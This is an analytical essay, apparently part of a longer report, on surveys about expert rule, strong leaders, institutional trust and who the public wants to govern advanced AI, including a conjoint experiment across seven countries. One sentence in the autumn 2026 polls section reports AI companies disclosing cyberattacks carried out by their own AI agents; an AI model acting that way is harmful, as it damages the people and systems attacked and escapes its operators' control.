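The 3,576 Americans in the survey answered online from 20 to 26 March 2023. The UnPopulist's *Americans May Be Turning Against Representative Democracy* reports that 75% of them approved of representative democracy, 26% of a strong leader and 15% of military rule. Pew Research Center found that 59% of Americans who thought public health officials had handled COVID-19 well liked the idea of expert rule, compared with 35% of those who thought the officials had handled it badly. If nearly all Americans belonged to one of these groups, national support for expert rule was between 35% and 59%. That would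 put it below support for representative democracy and above support for a strong leader, the same order as in the median country.

Because people rated each system separately, they could approve of several. In India, 82% liked expert rule, according to Re: Russia, and 67% liked a strong leader, according to The Wire's *India leads in support for autocracy, military rule among surveyed nations*. So at least 49% of Indians liked both, and we can't tell whom they would back if the leader and the experts disagreed. The five systems include an elected legislature, which is a standing institution, but not a regulator, an international agency, or a commission of specialists that a legislature creates and can abolish.

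Between 2017 and 2023, support for expert rule rose in most of the countries with figures for both years, including Mexico, where it went from 53% to 73%. Support for a strong leader rose in eight of 22 countries and fell in four. Pew suggests that the pandemic made expert rule more attractive, and the American split over health officials is consistent with that. But people who already liked expert rule may have been more inclined to think well of the officials.

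Support for a strong leader was higher among less educated people in 15 countries and among poorer people in 11. It also tended to be lower in richer countries. The United States was a partial exception, because it had the highest income per person of the 24 countries but support for a strong leader was lower in about half of the others.

Americans have since become less satisfied with their own system. Pew Research Center's *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (2026) reports that 69% were dissatisfied in spring 2026, up from 62% a year earlier. The median across 16 high-income countries was 54%. But dissatisfied people don't necessarily want another system. In 2023, 65% of Americans were dissatisfied and 75% thought representative democracy was a good way to govern, so at least 40% held both views. Satisfaction can also change quickly with the government.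 In South Korea, it rose from 28% to 61% in a year, after an impeached president lost office and voters elected his opponent's party.

### What people hear in "strong leader"

The World Values Survey uses a similar set of ratings, but its strong leader "does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Pew's leader can act without interference from parliament or the courts, but voters could presumably still remove him. A person could reasonably accept one leader and reject the other. The difference would have been decisive for Alexander Hamilton, who defended a single executive because voters would know whom to blame.

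International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, asked about a strong leader in almost the same words as the World Values Survey. In eight countries more people liked the idea than disliked it, according to a report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Faith In Democracy on the Decline*. RBC-Ukraine's *Europe's drift toward dictatorship, experts explain dangers* (2026) reports that in a survey of five European countries in November and December 2025, a quarter of people would give a strong leader extraordinary powers even if that limited democratic procedures.

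The values surveys also ask about having experts, instead of the government, decide what is best for the country. In 2015 figures from an LSE (2016) blog post, 83% of Poles, 84% of Romanians and over half of Americans thought this was fairly or very good. According to the post, people may have different things in mind when they think of unelected experts.

In the United States, opinion about strong leaders depends heavily on who is president. The AmericasBarometer survey asks about having a strong leader "even if the leader bends the rules to get things done". According to Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026), Republican support rose by about 34 points to 58% between 2023, under Joe Biden, and 2025, under Donald Trump. In 2023 the idea had been more popular with Democrats. Republicans' views on the president's sole authority over nuclear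 weapons appear to have shifted in the same direction. Democratic support for a strong leader grew only a little under Biden, but the question has been asked under too few presidents to show whether Democrats would ever change as much. Because of the Republican shift, Pew's American figure of 26%, from the Biden years, may now be too low.

The Public Religion Research Institute, an American polling organisation, published a survey in October 2026 in which 37% agreed that Trump is "a strong leader" who should have whatever power he needs to make the country great again. In the same survey, 58% agreed that he is a potentially dangerous dictator whose power should be limited, according to Common Dreams' *Nearly 60% of Americans See Trump as 'Potentially Dangerous Dictator'* (2026). The 37% is higher than Pew's 26%, but this survey's statement names the leader and doesn't mention Congress or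 the courts, so someone could agree with it while expecting both to keep their powers.

### Stealth democracy

Some of the support for experts and for strong leaders may come from impatience with politics. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the American political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that most people don't want to make political decisions, give much advice to those who do, or know all the details. On this view, people want decision-makers who have nothing to gain personally, and would get involved only if they suspected self-interest. The title refers to a democracy that still exists but that people rarely notice.

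Four statements in a 1998 survey supply much of the evidence. In shortened form, they are:

- Elected officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and took action.
- Compromise in politics is really selling out one's principles.
- Government would run better if successful business people made the decisions.
- Government would run better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions, rather than politicians or the people.

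A large majority agreed with the first statement, but only about a third agreed with the one about experts, so being tired of political argument is much more common than wanting to hand decisions to somebody else. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also asked people to place themselves on a scale from direct democracy to institutional democracy, and on average they chose the middle. Respondents wanted to keep elected officials but move some of their power to the public. Taken literally, this means they wanted to be more involved. The book explains it as a way to stop politicians from serving themselves, though Hibbing and Theiss-Morse admit to taking "some interpretational liberties" in this part of the argument.

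The best-known challenge is *Who Wants to Deliberate—and Why?* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Neblo and colleagues. They invited Americans to online discussions with their own members of Congress and found much more interest than the stealth theory predicts, especially among people who took little part in ordinary party politics. If that is right, many people stay away from politics because they dislike its current form, and would take part in a better one. The finding is encouraging for Robert Dahl's "minipopulus", a randomly chosen group of citizens who would spend a year studying one issue. But Theiss-Morse argues in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), an article that shares the book's title, that more participation doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

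*Stealth Democracy Revisited* questions whether people want to defer to experts at all. The survey statement gives some reason for doubt, because it has experts replace both politicians and the public. People who only want politicians to listen to experts more have no statement that matches their view, and may choose this one as the nearest. Impatient people do not always favour experts either. *Are stealth democrats really committed to democracy* points out that many Americans prefer uncompromising leaders who act decisively. These people might be just as happy with a president who ignores both Congress and the scientists.

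### Technocratic attitudes in Europe

A single question about expert rule combines several beliefs. *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (Bertsou and Caramani, 2020) tried to separate them by surveying citizens of nine European democracies about three components of what it calls technocratic attitudes. Expertise is the belief that political decisions should rest on specialist knowledge and evidence. Elitism is the belief that ordinary people don't know what is good for them, so leaders should follow their own judgement. Anti-politics is the belief that parties and politicians do more harm than good. Respondents rated their agreement with several statements on each component, and the researchers grouped respondents by their pattern of answers.

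Bertsou and Caramani concluded that technocratic attitudes are pervasive and differ from populist ones, although the two overlap. Both start from distrust of party politicians, which explains the overlap. *Why do people like technocrats* describes the technocratic complaint that politicians who want to be re-elected give too much to particular interests, while independent experts are supposed to work out what is good for everyone. Populists make the same complaint but want politicians to obey the people.

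The three components suggest different roles for experts. Someone who believes only in expertise should be content with a panel that advises an elected government. Supporting guardianship also requires elitism, because Dahl's guardians must be free to overrule the public. Pew's question doesn't distinguish between these two groups, so its median of 58% for expert rule probably overstates support for guardianship.

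### Experts who advise and experts who decide

In a 2024 Pew survey of about 9,000 American adults, 51% thought scientists should take an active role in public policy debates about scientific issues, while 48% thought they should focus on establishing the facts and stay out of those debates, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). Pew Research Center's *Partisanship influences views on the role and value of scientific experts* reports that about six in ten wanted scientists to take an active role in 2019.

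Scientists who take an active role in a debate are still only giving advice. The 2024 survey also asked whether scientists are better or worse than other people at making policy decisions about scientific issues. The American Physical Society's APS News (2024) reports that 43% said scientists were usually better and 46% said they were neither better nor worse. Another 10% thought they were worse, according to SSTI. So most Americans did not think scientists made better policy decisions, even about science. Even the 43% who did may not have wanted scientists in charge, because, as David Estlund argues, knowing better does not confer a right to rule.

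About three in four Americans in the survey trusted scientists, and 48% wanted scientists to stay out of policy debates, so at least 23% held both views. Some of these people may have wanted scientists to answer when officials consult them, but the question did not offer that option. Eri Bertsou has since run an experiment on which parts of a decision people would leave to experts.

Democrats were also far more likely than Republicans to support an active role for scientists (67% to 35%). A panel of scientists that decided about nuclear weapons or AI would therefore face partisan argument, however carefully a government chose its members.

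### Confidence in the people and bodies that might decide

Gallup asks Americans every year whether they have "a great deal", "quite a lot", "some" or "very little" confidence in each of a list of institutions. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone from 1 to 15 June 2026. The best recent figures for scientists are in Pew Research Center's *Americans' confidence in scientists* (2026), published in January, which measures confidence that scientists will act in the public's best interests.

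| Decider | Answers counted | All US adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency | A great deal or quite a lot | 27% | 74% | 4% |
| Congress | A great deal or quite a lot | 9% | 14% | 4% |
| Supreme Court | A great deal or quite a lot | 27% | 52% | 12% |
| Military | A great deal or quite a lot | 61% | 88% | 42% |
| Large technology companies | A great deal or quite a lot | 20% | 29% | 13% |
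| Scientists | A great deal or a fair amount | 77% | 65% | 90% |

The figure for scientists is not strictly comparable with the others, because "a fair amount" is easier to agree to than "quite a lot". In 2025, 10% of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress. Yet 32% had at least a fair amount of trust in the legislative branch, according to Semafor's *Americans' trust in govt nears five-decade low, poll finds* (2025). Trust has also fallen on the milder scale. In October 2026, Jones (2026) reported record low trust in all three branches in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*. When Gallup asked the same question about science and the military in 2025, confidence was about the same, at 61% for science and 62% for the military (Deseret News, 2025).

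Most people seem to judge the presidency by who is president. After Trump returned to office, Republicans' confidence in the presidency rose by 73 points from one survey to the next, to 80%. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* finds that confidence in institutions generally now varies with who holds political power. Lifetime appointments don't fully protect judges from this. In July 2026 approval of the Supreme Court's work fell to a record low of 33%, and Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) attributes the change mainly to Republicans.

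Trust in the military has fallen too. The Reagan Institute, an American policy institute, surveyed 2,508 adults from 4 to 12 November 2026, and 41% had "a great deal" of trust and confidence in the military. The figure was 49% in 2025 and 70% in 2018, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). Gallup's figure fell much less over the same eight years, from 74% to 61%. Part of the reason may be that Gallup also counts people who answer "quite a lot", so its total doesn't change when someone moves from "a great deal" to that answer. In the Reagan survey, 54% said the president's performance as commander in chief had reduced their confidence in the military. A great deal of confidence in the military is now more common among Republicans (58%) than Democrats (30%), so a general who resisted a reckless order might no longer be able to count on trust from both parties.

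### Why confidence doesn't settle who should decide

Congress has the lowest rating in Gallup's list, yet Americans regularly want it to have a veto. In the Reagan survey, 69% said the president should need its approval before a sustained military campaign against a country that threatens US interests. If the share with confidence in Congress was still Gallup's 9% in November, at least 60% of Americans wanted approval from a body they had little confidence in. That is reasonable, because a second decider can prevent some wrongful approvals even if it is not very good, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. People may also want Congress involved because it makes action harder, which is probably why some want it to approve nuclear use.

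High confidence in an institution is an equally poor guide to whether people want it to govern. In 2023, 60% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, but only 15% thought military rule would be a good system. Most people who trusted the military evidently trusted it to do its present job rather than to run the country.

Confidence in a leader also varies with the decision, even among that leader's supporters, which a general question about strong leaders would not show. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) to a survey of US adults from 28 September to 4 October shows that 69% of Republicans and people who lean Republican were confident that Trump could use military force wisely, but only 57% were confident that he could make good decisions about AI policy. Among all adults, the figures were 37% and 31%.

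General questions about strong leaders also leave out what makes nuclear decisions unusual: how much time there is, how many people could die and whether anyone could reverse the decision. It would not be inconsistent to reject a leader without checks as a way to run a country but accept one for the ten minutes before a missile lands, or to like a strong leader for dealing with crime or a slow bureaucracy but be horrified at the thought of one person starting a nuclear war.

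Attitudes to experts depend heavily on which experts people have in mind. In 2023 many Americans were probably thinking of the health officials they had watched during the pandemic. They might feel quite differently about nuclear strategists, or about AI researchers who would be judging their own employers' models.

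## Surveys on who should govern advanced AI

Unlike polls about nuclear weapons, polls about AI often include experts as an option, and Americans usually rank them first. When experts are not on the list, many people choose some kind of partnership or reject every option. Few polls offer a president as an option. In two that did, 11% and 4% of respondents chose the president, so the public probably does not want a president to govern AI alone. It is much less clear whether people would prefer an institution or an expert panel, because "independent experts" could work in either.

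### The RAND survey

In March and April 2025, the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults and offered them an unusually wide choice of institutions to govern advanced AI. Sargent and colleagues first asked how important it was for a "responsible entity" to oversee AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48% chose the maximum of 10 and 78% chose at least 6. The question's examples of a responsible entity were the US government and a non-profit organisation, so people with opposite views of government could both choose 10.

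The next question asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" AI systems as they became more capable. Respondents saw these answers in random order and had to pick one:

- The US government
- A foreign government
- Private firms
- A public-private partnership
- A multinational partnership
- No oversight necessary
- None of the above

"None of the above" was the most common answer. The two partnerships came next, and together they drew more than half of the respondents who did not choose "none of the above". These results imply that more than a fifth of the sample chose "none of the above". If N% chose it, the partnerships together had more than half of the remaining 100 − N, but each had less than N. So 2N is greater than (100 − N)/2, which means N is above 20.

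Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some respondents surely meant it that way, since there was no "don't know" option. But the list also lacked independent experts, Congress, the president and any regulator separate from "the U.S. Government". Anyone who wanted one of these had to choose the nearest answer or "none of the above", so some of the people counted as having no opinion may have had a clear one.

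The two questions were also about different jobs. An electricity company operates a nuclear reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees it. Someone who wants companies to run AI models under strict federal supervision could sensibly answer "private firms" to RAND's second question and look like an opponent of regulation. Choosing a multinational partnership is just as ambiguous, since it could mean an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency or a shared laboratory that runs the models itself, which some researchers call a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre.

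Sargent and colleagues chose this wording because they thought the public would find it easier to say who should run AI than to judge abstract designs for governing it. They also point out that many proposals would restrict who may run the most capable models. These are fair reasons, but they don't address who should license and inspect the operators. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote reactors and keep them safe, and its example shows why it can matter that separate bodies do these jobs.

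In the same survey, people who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms over "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues estimated this with a multinomial logit model, holding age, sex, income and other opinions constant. With each extra point of concern, the odds of choosing the US government rather than "none of the above" were about 1.14 times as high (e^0.135), and the odds of choosing private firms were about 1.11 times as high. Someone five points more worried therefore had roughly twice the odds of choosing the US government. Concern about China had no clear relationship with choosing either partnership.

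Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring AI was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership, about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government, and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. These associations suggest that people who worry more about safety tend to want other countries involved, whereas those who worry more about China tend to want American control. At least half the sample must have had both concerns, since 72% rated their concern about China at 6 or more and 78% rated the importance of monitoring AI that highly.

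### When experts are on the list

The largest survey to include experts as an answer option comes from Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude AI models. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. When asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43% said independent experts, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local government, and 15% AI companies.

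Experts were also the most common choice in an October 2026 poll by Navigator Research, a progressive American polling group, which let people choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48% chose independent experts from outside the government and the AI industry. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, while AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, got 21% each. Another 17% trusted none of the bodies listed.

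Fathom's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,036 people, conducted from 29 January to 4 February 2026. Respondents rated several groups separately on whether they trusted them to lead the "AI transition". They trusted experts more than tech companies and federal agencies, as in Fathom's two earlier waves. Elected officials came well behind, at 37%.

The sponsors each have an interest in the subject. Anthropic would have to obey whatever regulator the government set up. Fathom promotes "independent verification organisations", private bodies of experts that would check AI products, so a win for independent experts suits it. But Anthropic published a result in which companies like itself came last, and it has proposed that the government be able to block dangerous AI models. The sponsors' surveys had the same winner, which is reassuring given how different their interests are.

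Levels of trust vary much more between surveys than the order does. Fathom found that 61% trusted tech companies to lead the transition, while Anthropic found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, although the surveys were about two months apart. "Tech companies" may remind people of the firm that made their phone. Leading a transition is also a vaguer job than making decisions about AI, so it is easier to trust a company with it. Citing only one of these figures could suggest either that most Americans trust the industry or that very few do.

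*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans from June 2018, before most people had used a chatbot. It asked how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop and manage AI in the public's interest. Scientists were ahead in this survey too, with 50% having a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, compared with 49% for the US military. No organisation had the confidence of more than half the public. The figures for researchers and the military were about developing AI, so they don't show that Americans wanted either group to regulate it.

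"Independent experts" is an attractive answer partly because it leaves open who would appoint the experts and how anyone could remove them. Someone who accepts all of Robert Dahl's objections to rule by experts could still choose it. "Independent" also sounds favorable, while "the federal government" reminds people of what they dislike about Washington.

An agency gets more support when the pollster describes it. Only 20% of Anthropic's respondents trusted the federal government to make decisions, but a third of Navigator's included an agency like the Food and Drug Administration in their choices. In autumn 2026, 74% of voters in a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The questions differ too much to show how much a good description raises support, but they suggest that people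 who reject "the government" are often rejecting the politicians who run it.

An older survey gives more specific reasons for this distrust. Fathom's *Polling Report Summary July 2024* (2024) found that 83% of American voters were concerned that the government lacked the expertise to handle AI, and 79% were concerned that policymakers were too slow. More voters trusted a public-private coalition that included companies, scholars and policy experts to help develop safeguards (65%) than trusted AI companies (50%) or the federal government (45%). An agency with enough scientists would address the concern about expertise, but probably not the one about speed.

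Seventy-four percent of voters wanted a bipartisan agency, but this might be harder to give them after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because a president could probably dismiss the members from the other party.

### International bodies

Support for an international body varies widely depending on what the survey calls it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, respondents ranked "international scientific organizations" first and "national government agencies" a very close second. About half chose either international or independent scientific organisations.

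The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and concludes from this survey that policymakers have "a clear mandate" for caution. Its questionnaire described "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and asked about benefits as well as risks. Including descriptions is better than asking people about terms they have never heard, but it may have made respondents think about more dangerous systems than those they use. People imagining a machine cleverer than any human have more reason to want scientists from many countries involved than people imagining a chatbot.

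An international body's name probably also affects its support. An international scientific organisation came first in the institute's survey, but international bodies got 20% in Anthropic's, and only 21% of Navigator's respondents put an organisation like one run by the UN in their top three. People associate "scientific" with expert panels and the UN with diplomats. The surveys also listed different alternatives and allowed different numbers of answers, so the name can't explain the whole gap.

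In Fathom's 2026 survey, 47% of Americans supported international cooperation on AI, but only 34% did if the United States had to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. Americans in 1945 also much preferred mutual restraint on the atomic bomb to sharing its secret. Americans would probably be more willing to support a treaty that limits every country than an agency that could overrule Washington, even if both improved safety equally.

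People in other countries also seem open to international rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a seven-country experiment in which citizens tended to prefer international collaboration to national authority. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About three quarters wanted international laws on AI, around seven in ten wanted regulation by national governments, and about seven in ten wanted government and industry to regulate AI together. Respondents could support all of these, so the survey doesn't show which they would choose if an international rule conflicted with a national one.

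Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on this study and several others, finds that Southeast Asians have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. The federal government's weak results in American polls may therefore have more to do with American politics than with AI.

British pollsters have offered an option that American polls usually lack, an independent regulator with legal powers and independence from politicians. In most American polls, people who want both have to choose between "experts" and "the federal government". The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, published a survey of 3,513 UK residents in March 2025. More than 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety, and 88%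 thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. In the institutes' previous survey, published in 2023, 41% said an independent regulator should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, making it the most common choice.

### The polls of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 several American AI companies had disclosed cyberattacks by their own AI agents. In late September Donald Trump and the heads of leading firms signed a voluntary accord under which the firms would police themselves. Polls from these weeks show little faith in self-regulation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia by telephone from 7 to 15 October. Nearly seven in ten, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, thought the US government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies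 to regulate themselves.

Respondents given only these two answers can't choose both. Julie Durham, a Georgia Republican who uses ChatGPT often, told the newspaper, "I think it's got to be dual." Many Americans seem to agree with her when pollsters offer that option. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Americans wanted companies and the government to share responsibility for managing AI. They tended to doubt that companies would manage it responsibly by themselves, and more people thought the government's role was to restrict AI than to promote it.

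They don't have much faith in the government either. In an earlier CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 US adults, conducted from 13 to 15 May, two thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Sharing responsibility between two bodies that people distrust makes sense if either can stop something dangerous, but it could also let each blame the other, as Alexander Hamilton warned.

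The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% of US adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed this. The 86% is impressive because respondents were accepting a possible slowdown. But the question left open who would write the standards or check that companies met them. A federal regulator, a scientific society and a private testing firm could all claim to provide independent standards, and the companies would much prefer some of these to others. The same poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

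Many Americans want more government action on AI but do not trust the government to handle it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans polled in October. In it, 76% said the government did too little to regulate AI, and 78% said the same about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run it. On data centres, 59% did not trust the national government at all to do what was best for society, so at least 37% wanted more regulation from a government they did not trust at all on the subject. Similarly, in a 2026 result from Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make the decisions. At least 51% therefore wanted government involvement without trusting the federal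 government to decide.

These views can be consistent, since someone can distrust a regulator yet prefer it to an unregulated company, and even more people (71%) did not trust big tech companies at all on data centres. But *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people with more trust in the government's power to regulate were more likely to support regulating AI. If trust in the government falls further, support for regulation could fall too.

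Neither political party is an obvious choice to govern AI, either. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times reports that about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of the people in each party thought their own was better equipped to handle it. So not all of the 67% who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI wanted the Democrats to take over. This helps explain why experts and bipartisan agencies are popular, since both are meant to keep either party from controlling the decision.

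Some voters may want a more direct say. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. That result is unsurprising given the alternative. The poll doesn't show whether people want a referendum, a vote in Congress or something like Dahl's assembly of randomly chosen citizens.

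AI also came last of 13 issues these voters said they cared about, so many of their views on who should govern it may not be firm. But Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. Answers from before that rise may differ from what people would say now.

### What AI specialists want

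AI specialists have a stake in who governs AI, but they know more about what an overseer would have to do. In a 2023 Axios survey of 213 American computer science professors, more chose a federal agency than a global organisation or treaty, by 15 percentage points. If the professors were a random sample, the margin of error on that gap would be about 10 points, so the agency's lead is probably not due to chance.

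However, they were no more attached to the federal government than the public is, because the agency they chose could be new and well designed. Specialists are gloomier about the existing government. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2024, 53% of 1,013 American AI experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of US adults. Similarly, 55% of the experts and 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Specialists and the public disagree widely about how AI will affect jobs and healthcare, but their views on whom to trust with it are fairly close.

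### Would a president do better if more polls offered one?

Most polls on who should govern advanced AI did not offer respondents a single leader as an option, so the apparent support for institutions does not show that Americans prefer them to a single leader. RAND's list did not include a president, and neither Anthropic nor the Future of Life Institute reports a result for one.

In the two exceptions, the Fox News poll of December 2025 and the survey of professors, Congress did better than the president. The voters answered while Trump was president and the professors while Joe Biden was, so dislike of one man can't explain both results. But the 4% of professors who chose the White House were only about nine people. Professors also aren't typical of Americans, and nobody knows how the public would have answered under Biden.

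Adding a president to the other lists probably would not change the winner. If a president took 11 points in Anthropic's survey, as in the Fox poll, and all of them came from independent experts, the experts would fall from 43% to 32%, still ahead of the federal government's 20%. In Navigator's poll, the same shift would lower the experts from 48% to 37%, still ahead of the new agency's 33%. A president may get less than 11% in these surveys, since Fox's list had no experts or agency. The Future of Life Institute's result could change more easily because its top two answers were so close. But a president would probably take more votes from national agencies than from international scientists, which would widen the gap.

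In the RAND survey, it is hard to tell how much of the support for "the U.S. government" is support for a president. Someone who wants Trump to take charge of AI could choose the same answer as someone who wants Congress to take charge to restrain him.

So the low support for a president is not only due to his absence from the lists. But the polls don't show that people prefer institutions to experts, and in several of them experts scored far higher than the government. The polls also don't cover emergencies, when the case for a single leader is strongest.

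| Survey | Sample | Options reported | Winner | President's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | 2,000 US adults | Rated separately: university researchers, military, scientific organisations, tech companies, governments and others | University researchers 50%, military 49% | None reported |
| Axios, summer 2023 | 213 US computer science professors | Federal agency, global organisation or treaty, Congress, White House, private sector | Federal agency 37% | 4% |
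| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | 2,000 US adults | US government, foreign government, private firms, public-private partnership, multinational partnership, no oversight, none of the above | None of the above, then the two partnerships | Not offered |
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September – 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | International scientific organisations, national agencies, independent scientific organisations, AI companies | International scientific organisations, with national agencies very close | None reported |
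| Anthropic, 1 November – 11 December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Independent experts, federal government, international bodies, state and local government, AI companies | Independent experts 43% | None reported |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 US registered voters | Tech industry, state governments, Congress, president, no regulation | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, too close to separate | 11% |
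| Fathom, 29 January – 4 February 2026 | 2,036 Americans | Rated separately: independent experts, tech companies, federal agencies, elected officials | Independent experts 71% | None reported |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Americans, who could pick three | Independent experts, new federal agency, AI companies, international organisation, none of those listed | Independent experts 48% | None reported |
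| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 7–15 October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | US government, or companies regulating themselves | US government, nearly 70% | Not offered |

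## Experiments and briefed surveys

A poll that finds support for a new federal agency can't show which of the agency's features people like. Conjoint experiments address this by splitting a proposal into its parts. Many poll respondents have also probably never thought about the question before, so briefed surveys give people information and arguments before they answer.

### How a conjoint experiment isolates one feature

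Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment on AI regulation in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A pair might look like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
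| Who would develop it | Technology firms | Government authorities |
| Where it would apply | International level | National level |

The respondent chooses one proposal and then rates both from 1 to 7. If she chooses Proposal 1, nobody can tell whether safety, the firms or the international level persuaded her. But a computer picked each proposal's features at random, so over thousands of pairs, the proposals from governments had on average the same mix of purposes and levels as those from firms. So if people chose the government proposals more often, the word "government" must have been the reason.

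To measure this, researchers count the wins and losses for each version of each feature. When the respondent picks Proposal 1, its versions (safety, firms and the international level) each get a win, and those in Proposal 2 (innovation, government and the national level) each get a loss. A version's marginal mean is its wins divided by its appearances. One proposal in every pair must win, so a version that makes no difference has a marginal mean of 50%.

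Across the seven countries, safety had a marginal mean of about 56% and innovation about 44%, a gap of 12.5 points. Government led firms, and international regulation led national regulation, by 2.9 points each. For the sample pair above, Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that Proposal 1 would win 56% of its contests against randomly drawn opponents and Proposal 2 would win 44%, because Proposal 1's advantage on safety outweighs its less popular choice of regulator.

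These gaps are smaller than the underlying preferences, because in many pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When both were for safety, one won and one lost, which pulled the marginal mean for safety towards 50%. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals, and the survey never paired identical ones, so each proposal could be paired with seven others, four of which had a different purpose. When the purposes differed, safety beat innovation by about 61% to 39%. With the same correction, government won about 52.5% of the time against firms, and international regulation won about 52.6% of the time against national regulation.

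People cared a good deal about what the regulation was for but rather little about who wrote it. This is some evidence against the public having a firm view about who should decide.

### Seven countries

Preferences differ widely between countries, which the averages don't show. The table gives the gap in marginal means in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
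|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 (unclear) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 (unclear) | 1.6 (unclear) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (unclear) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means the gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety, but the Chinese and Indian results are significant only if the answers are left unweighted.

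Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States clearly preferred regulation by government to regulation by firms, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private regulators where the state is less able to govern a complex technology. Five countries preferred international regulation. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, where Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. An international body could do little about advanced AI without these two countries, where public support for it is weakest.

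The experiment's introduction described the international option as rules "agreed internationally by many countries", which sounds more like a treaty than an agency with power over governments. Americans were indifferent even to this mild version. This is consistent with polling in which their support for cooperation dropped when ceding control was mentioned.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach of promoting innovation, relying on firms and keeping regulation national is furthest from what the public wants. This is right, but nearly all of the gap comes from aiming at innovation rather than safety. By their estimates, Americans would choose a proposal with those three features 40% of the time. Putting the government in charge instead of firms would raise that to 43%, while keeping firms in charge but making safety the aim would raise it to 57%.

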